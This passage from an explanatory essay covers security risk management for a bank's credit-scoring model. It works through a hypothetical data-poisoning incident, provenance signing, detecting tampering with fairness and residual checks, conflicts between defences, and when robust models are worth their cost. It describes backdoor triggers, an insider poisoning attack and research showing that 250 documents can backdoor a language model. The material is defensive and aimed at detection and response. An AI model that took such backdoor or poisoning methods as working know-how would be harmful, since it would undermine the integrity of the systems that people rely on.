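A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is sound. A publisher can validly sign a model that contains a backdoor. The 2025 specification also did not cover where a model's training data came from. Maruseac and colleagues say that such details are planned, but they would still be the publisher's own claims, and a signature would not show whether they are true.

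The bank can keep better records for models it trains itself. At each stage, it signs a record containing the hashes of that stage's inputs. The training record lists the training data, code, settings and random numbers, the test report lists the weights and test data, and the approval identifies the test report. Anyone investigating a loan decision can follow these records back to the data. They can also start from a corrupt file and find every model that used it.

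*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) suggests starting this chain with the individual records. The bank would sign each borrower's data together with the outcome, so that changing either later would invalidate the signature. An attacker would then have to falsify records before the bank signs them. Signing would not stop a broker who invents borrowers, but it would protect older data, which the bank could go back to.

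Signing individual records does not reveal whether someone has deleted or duplicated any of them, because the remaining signatures are still valid. Chang and colleagues' attacker did damage just by choosing which genuine records entered the training set. The bank therefore also needs a signature on the complete list of records.

### An alteration found three months later

Suppose the bank has a file of 12,000 past borrowers, 480 of whom came through one broker. On 20 February the bank signs the file and stores a copy offline. On 1 March a contractor working with the broker changes the records of 144 of the broker's borrowers from "defaulted" to "repaid". This lowers the recorded default rate among the broker's borrowers from 50% to 20%, so a model trained on the file will favour the broker's future customers.

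On 10 March the developers split the file into 10,000 training records and 2,000 test records, then train model 8. A validator approves it on 1 April, and it replaces model 7, which the bank approved the previous October. On 1 June a routine check finds 144 records with invalid signatures. If the training program had run the same check on 10 March, training would not have started.

The bank should first stop model 8 from making decisions and cut off the contractor's access. Staff should copy the altered file, the weights in memory and the access logs before anyone restarts or repairs a machine.

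They also need to find out when the tampering began. The file is dated 1 March, but the contractor could have changed the date too. The signed copy proves only that the records were intact on 20 February. Until independent logs confirm the later date, the bank should suspect everything it has built from the file since 20 February.

The records of origin show that a second model, which sets credit limits, was trained on the same file and approved on 15 April. The bank can now sort its evidence. The table assumes that the altered records were split proportionally between the training and test sets.

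| Evidence | Status on 1 June | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model 8's accuracy and EOD | Void until recalculated | Both use recorded outcomes, and 24 in the test set are false |
| Model 8's SPD | Still correct | It does not use outcomes, and the other columns match the signed copy |
| Model 8's differential privacy, if the bank used it | Still holds | The guarantee covers false records, provided the code is the approved version |
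| Approval of model 8 | Void | The validator relied on false data |
| Approval of the credit-limit model | Void | It used the same file |
| Approval of model 7 | Still valid | Its data and tests are older, provided the contractor had no earlier access |

The bank can quickly correct the accuracy figure by taking the true outcomes from the signed copy. Fixing 24 of the 2,000 test records changes accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, so if the measured accuracy is 85.5%, the true accuracy is at least 84.3%. The bank might have accepted that accuracy in an uncompromised model. But it should not reinstate model 8, which would continue to favour the broker's customers.

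Model 7 can return to service if its files match the hashes in the October approval and it still performs well on recent applications. The bank must restore the old code, cut-off and feature definitions along with the weights.

Meanwhile, the developers train model 9 from the signed copy. They use the same code, settings, random numbers and division of borrowers as for model 8, so any difference between the two models comes from the altered records. Model 9 needs its own approval before it can decide loans, but the bank can already use it to review past decisions.

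Model 8 was in service for 61 days. At 1,000 applications a day, it made 61,000 decisions. Earlier decisions came from model 7 and need no review. The bank runs all 61,000 applications through model 9, and suppose the two models disagree on 600:

- Model 8 approved 450 applicants whom model 9 would have refused. About 370 of them came through the broker. The bank checks these loans for fraud, but it cannot simply cancel loans to people who did nothing wrong.
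- Model 8 refused 150 applicants whom model 9 would have approved, because the false records also slightly shifted its other weights. The bank contacts these people and offers to reconsider.

This is possible only if the bank kept every application as the model received it, along with the model version and score. If it kept only the decisions, staff would have to collect the information again from applicants, some of whom would not reply.

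The bank should also mark the loans from these two months in its data. They went only to people model 8 approved, so if the developers train the next model on them without allowing for this, some of the damage could carry over to it.

Some of these decisions may also trigger legal duties to report the incident, as the previous section described.

### Using ordinary model checks to find attacks

*Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, Patrick Hall's 2019 list of attacks and defences for O'Reilly, argues that methods for finding honest mistakes in a model can also reveal attacks. For example, many banks already test whether their models treat protected groups differently, and the same test could expose deliberate discrimination.

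It would probably have missed the contractor's attack, because the broker's customers are not a protected group. The bank could run the same comparison on groups that someone might have a reason to favour. Hall suggests scoring the company's own employees, consultants and contractors and looking for unusually good results. The bank could also compare customers from different brokers in this way.

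Hall also recommends analysing residuals, the differences between what happened and what the model predicted. Suppose model 8 converts its scores into probabilities and has learned the false 20% default rate for the broker's customers. The test set contains 80 of these customers, so the model predicts about 16 defaults. According to the signed copy, 40 defaulted. If the true rate were 20%, the number of defaults would rarely differ from 16 by more than about 7.

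On 1 April, however, the test set contained the false outcomes and showed 16 defaults, the same number the model predicted. Without test records set aside before 1 March, residual analysis would not have revealed the attack until new borrowers began to default.

A benchmark model, which is a simple or trusted model that the bank keeps running beside the new one, can give an earlier warning. When the two differ too much, the bank uses the benchmark's answer or refers the application to a person. Suppose model 7 had been the benchmark in April, when 600 of 30,000 applications came through the broker. If the models had disagreed on 30% of the broker's applications and 3% of the rest, staff would have received 1,062 referrals, or about 35 a day.

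The overall rate of disagreement would have been 3.5% instead of 3%, an increase that is easy to overlook. Breaking the rate down by broker would have made the difference obvious. But a benchmark trained on the altered file would have learned the same false pattern and mostly agreed with model 8. Hall warns that the benchmark must stay secure and unchanged.

Some of his proposals are simple rules, such as rejecting impossible combinations of values. An insider might add code that approves anyone whose age is 0 and who has lived at the same address for 99 years, and this rule would block that trigger. It would not block the savings-account backdoor described earlier, because an applicant could really have such an account.

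Hall presents the list as brainstorming, says he is not a security expert, and reports no tests of them. The proposals are still worth trying because a bank that already runs these checks can extend them at little cost.

### Defences that weaken each other

Adding more defences does not always make a model safer. As mentioned earlier, adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain many such side effects. They measure how strongly a model memorises a record by

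P(correct, if trained on the record) − P(correct, if trained without it)

Suppose a model classifies a customer correctly 90% of the time if her record was in the training data and 80% of the time if it was not, a difference of 0.10. An attacker who guesses that her record was in the training data whenever the model is right has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 80%, so the attack is barely useful.

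Adversarial training makes the model classify each training record correctly even after small changes. This pushes the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to the other, away from those records. People outside the training data do not get the same margin. If the two figures became 97% and 77%, the difference would double to 0.20, and the attacker would do better on both counts. (These figures are invented.)

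A later paper, *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024), tries to predict which defences will clash. It identifies two causes. First, a later defence may remove a weakness that an earlier one relies on. For example, a company can plant a harmless backdoor in its own model as a watermark, to prove ownership if someone steals the model. If the company later removes backdoors, it also destroys its watermark. Second, a later defence may overwrite the changes an earlier one made.

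Their method uses a few questions based on these causes to predict whether two defences will conflict. If both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training), it predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict when the earlier one uses a weakness that the later one reduces.

They tested the method on 30 pairs of defences that nobody had studied before, and it was right about 27. That sounds better than it is, because 22 of the pairs were compatible, so someone who always predicted "compatible" would have been right about 22. The method recognised all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight real conflicts. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two kinds of pair, was therefore

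(100% + 62.5%) / 2 ≈ 81%

Adjusting the defences' settings resolved one of the three conflicts the method had missed, which raised the figure to 86%. A simpler rule, which allows any two defences that act at different stages, scored 36%. The method also got seven of eight pairs from earlier research right, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had used earlier research to design it.

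One conflict it missed was severe. A model trained to resist altered images of faces classified 37% of them correctly, but none after the researchers pruned it, removing some of its weights to weaken backdoors.

The credit model would need more testing than this, because Duddu and colleagues used only images of clothes and faces and did not test the ten pairs in which both defences act during training. One of these pairs is adversarial training and DP-SGD, which the bank might well want to use together. The method predicts that they will conflict, although some earlier researchers found ways to combine them by redesigning the training. The bank can use the method to decide which combinations to try first, but it should repeat all its accuracy, fairness and privacy tests on the combined model.

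### Whether robust models are worth their cost

A robust model is one that an attacker cannot easily manipulate, for example because of adversarial training. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies do not need one, because changing the system around the model is usually cheaper. They compare the cost of errors with and without robust training. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. The costs are equal when

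cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

If both kinds of error cost the same, this is pA. In their example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust version is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. The formula leaves out the cost of training, which they say can be 100 to more than 1,000 times higher for a robust model. That difference matters for a large neural network but hardly for the bank's weighted sum.

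For the bank, with an accuracy of 85.5%, the answer depends on how common and how expensive attacks are:

| Share of applications that are attacks | Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | The same | 0.03 points |
| 0.03% | 100 times | 2.5 points |
| 0.003% | 100 times | 0.26 points |
| 1% | 100 times | 43 points |

The second and third rows show why system design is useful. If checking incomes with employers prevents nine in ten attacks, the bank should be willing to give up only about a tenth as much accuracy for a robust model.

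Fraudsters in China obtained $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's facial recognition. Raff and colleagues note that in-person registration and a cryptographic key for each user would have been more reliable than a better recognition model. They also suggest limiting who can query a model, retraining it regularly so that attacks go out of date, and auditing a random sample of its predictions. Auditing also helps to estimate p. If 10,000 audited applications include no attacks, the bank can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.03%.

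The last row of the table shows a weakness of using a fixed p in the calculation. If brokers discover a reliable way to fool the model and share it, attacks could rise from 0.03% to 1% of applications within weeks. A robust model that had not seemed worthwhile would then be well worth having. Raff and colleagues accept that the balance will change over time and recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans.

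Raff and colleagues are less convincing on poisoning, which they rate as unrealistic for the average company based on their own judgement and the lack of known cases. A successful poisoning attack may never become public, and Souly and colleagues have since shown that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The 2025 version of Raff and colleagues' paper adds that the ratings may not apply to a particular company or use.

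The 2023 version makes an exception for banks, saying that robustness should be a primary concern for them because the potential rewards attract constant attacks. Even so, the bank would do best to start with measures such as checking incomes and signing records, and then calculate whether the remaining attacks justify a less accurate model. The objection is to defences that reduce the model's accuracy, and most measures in the programme described here do not.

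### Harms that no attacker causes

A more serious objection is that a programme built around security may neglect failures that no attacker caused. The credit model, for example, had an SPD of 0.17 before anyone tampered with it, and signing every record would not reduce that disparity.

Suppose honest errors would make one model in ten unfair, and the bank's fairness test misses half of these because many applicants have not stated their group, so 5% of models enter service unfair. Tampering makes another 1% unfair and always escapes detection. Halving the risk of tampering would reduce the share of models that enter service unfair by 0.5 percentage points. Collecting better group data, so that the test missed only a quarter of the honest errors, would reduce it by 2.5 points, so this bank should spend its next pound on group data.

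Security comes first in the risk management programme because the bank needs intact records to compare its risks. If someone can edit the test results, the bank cannot know how often accidental errors occur. Once the bank can make the comparison, it may find that another risk deserves a larger budget than security.

Much of the programme also helps when the cause is an accident. If a faulty file conversion had changed the 144 outcomes, the bank would have used the same signed copy, restored the same model and reviewed the same 61,000 decisions. The rest of its response would have been almost the same, apart from the steps involving the contractor's access and the fraud checks.

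But no security measure can establish whether the bank should use a model for a certain purpose, or whether the past decisions the model was trained on were fair. Someone outside the security team has to ask those questions and be able to refuse approval.

Security measures can cause harm. Suppose the bank accepts only income figures that an employer confirms, to stop applicants from exaggerating. Self-employed people cannot supply these, and if they are more common in one group, the rule may widen the gap in approvals between groups. The bank should therefore repeat its fairness tests whenever it adds a security check, and include in those tests everyone who dropped out because of the check.

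### Who does the work, and how a small lender can manage

The head of lending should be responsible for the credit model as a whole, because the lending department benefits from it and decides how to use it. But the head of lending should not control the evidence about the model. The security team can hold the signing keys and access records, while the validation team holds the test records and has the power to approve the model. Internal audit can check that nobody has gained the power to both change a model and approve it.

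Suspending a model should be easier than restoring it. After a serious alert, any staff member on duty should be able to switch from model 8 to model 7 without asking the head of lending, but only the validators should be able to switch back. Agreeing on this rule in advance makes it less likely that staff will repeat the mistake OpenAI's staff made on 27 June, when they received an alert and let the test continue.

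At least once a year, the bank should practise restoring an old model and rescoring a week of past decisions. This often reveals that a file is missing or that nobody remembers how to run the old code, problems much better found before an incident.

A small lender cannot have a separate team for each task. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. But a lender with five employees and one model also has far fewer files to protect and people to supervise. It could manage with these measures:

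- One employee maintains the model and another approves every change.
- An outside accountant keeps a signed copy of the data, the model and the test records.
- The software records every application, score and model version.
- The lender keeps the previous approved version ready to use.
- An outside specialist reviews the model once a year and after any breach.

If the lender buys its model from a supplier, it probably cannot inspect the training data. But it can insist on signed versions and advance notice of changes, and it can test each version on its own recent loans, which the supplier has not seen.

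Small samples make attacks harder to detect. If the lender checks 50 decisions a month and finds no manipulation, it can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of that month's decisions were affected. After a year of clean checks, the limit falls to about 0.5% of the year's decisions.

A small lender can do without its model for a while more easily than a large one. If it receives 200 applications a month and an experienced employee needs 20 minutes for each, deciding them all by hand takes about 67 hours. The lender can therefore switch off a model it no longer trusts and take its time to find out what went wrong.
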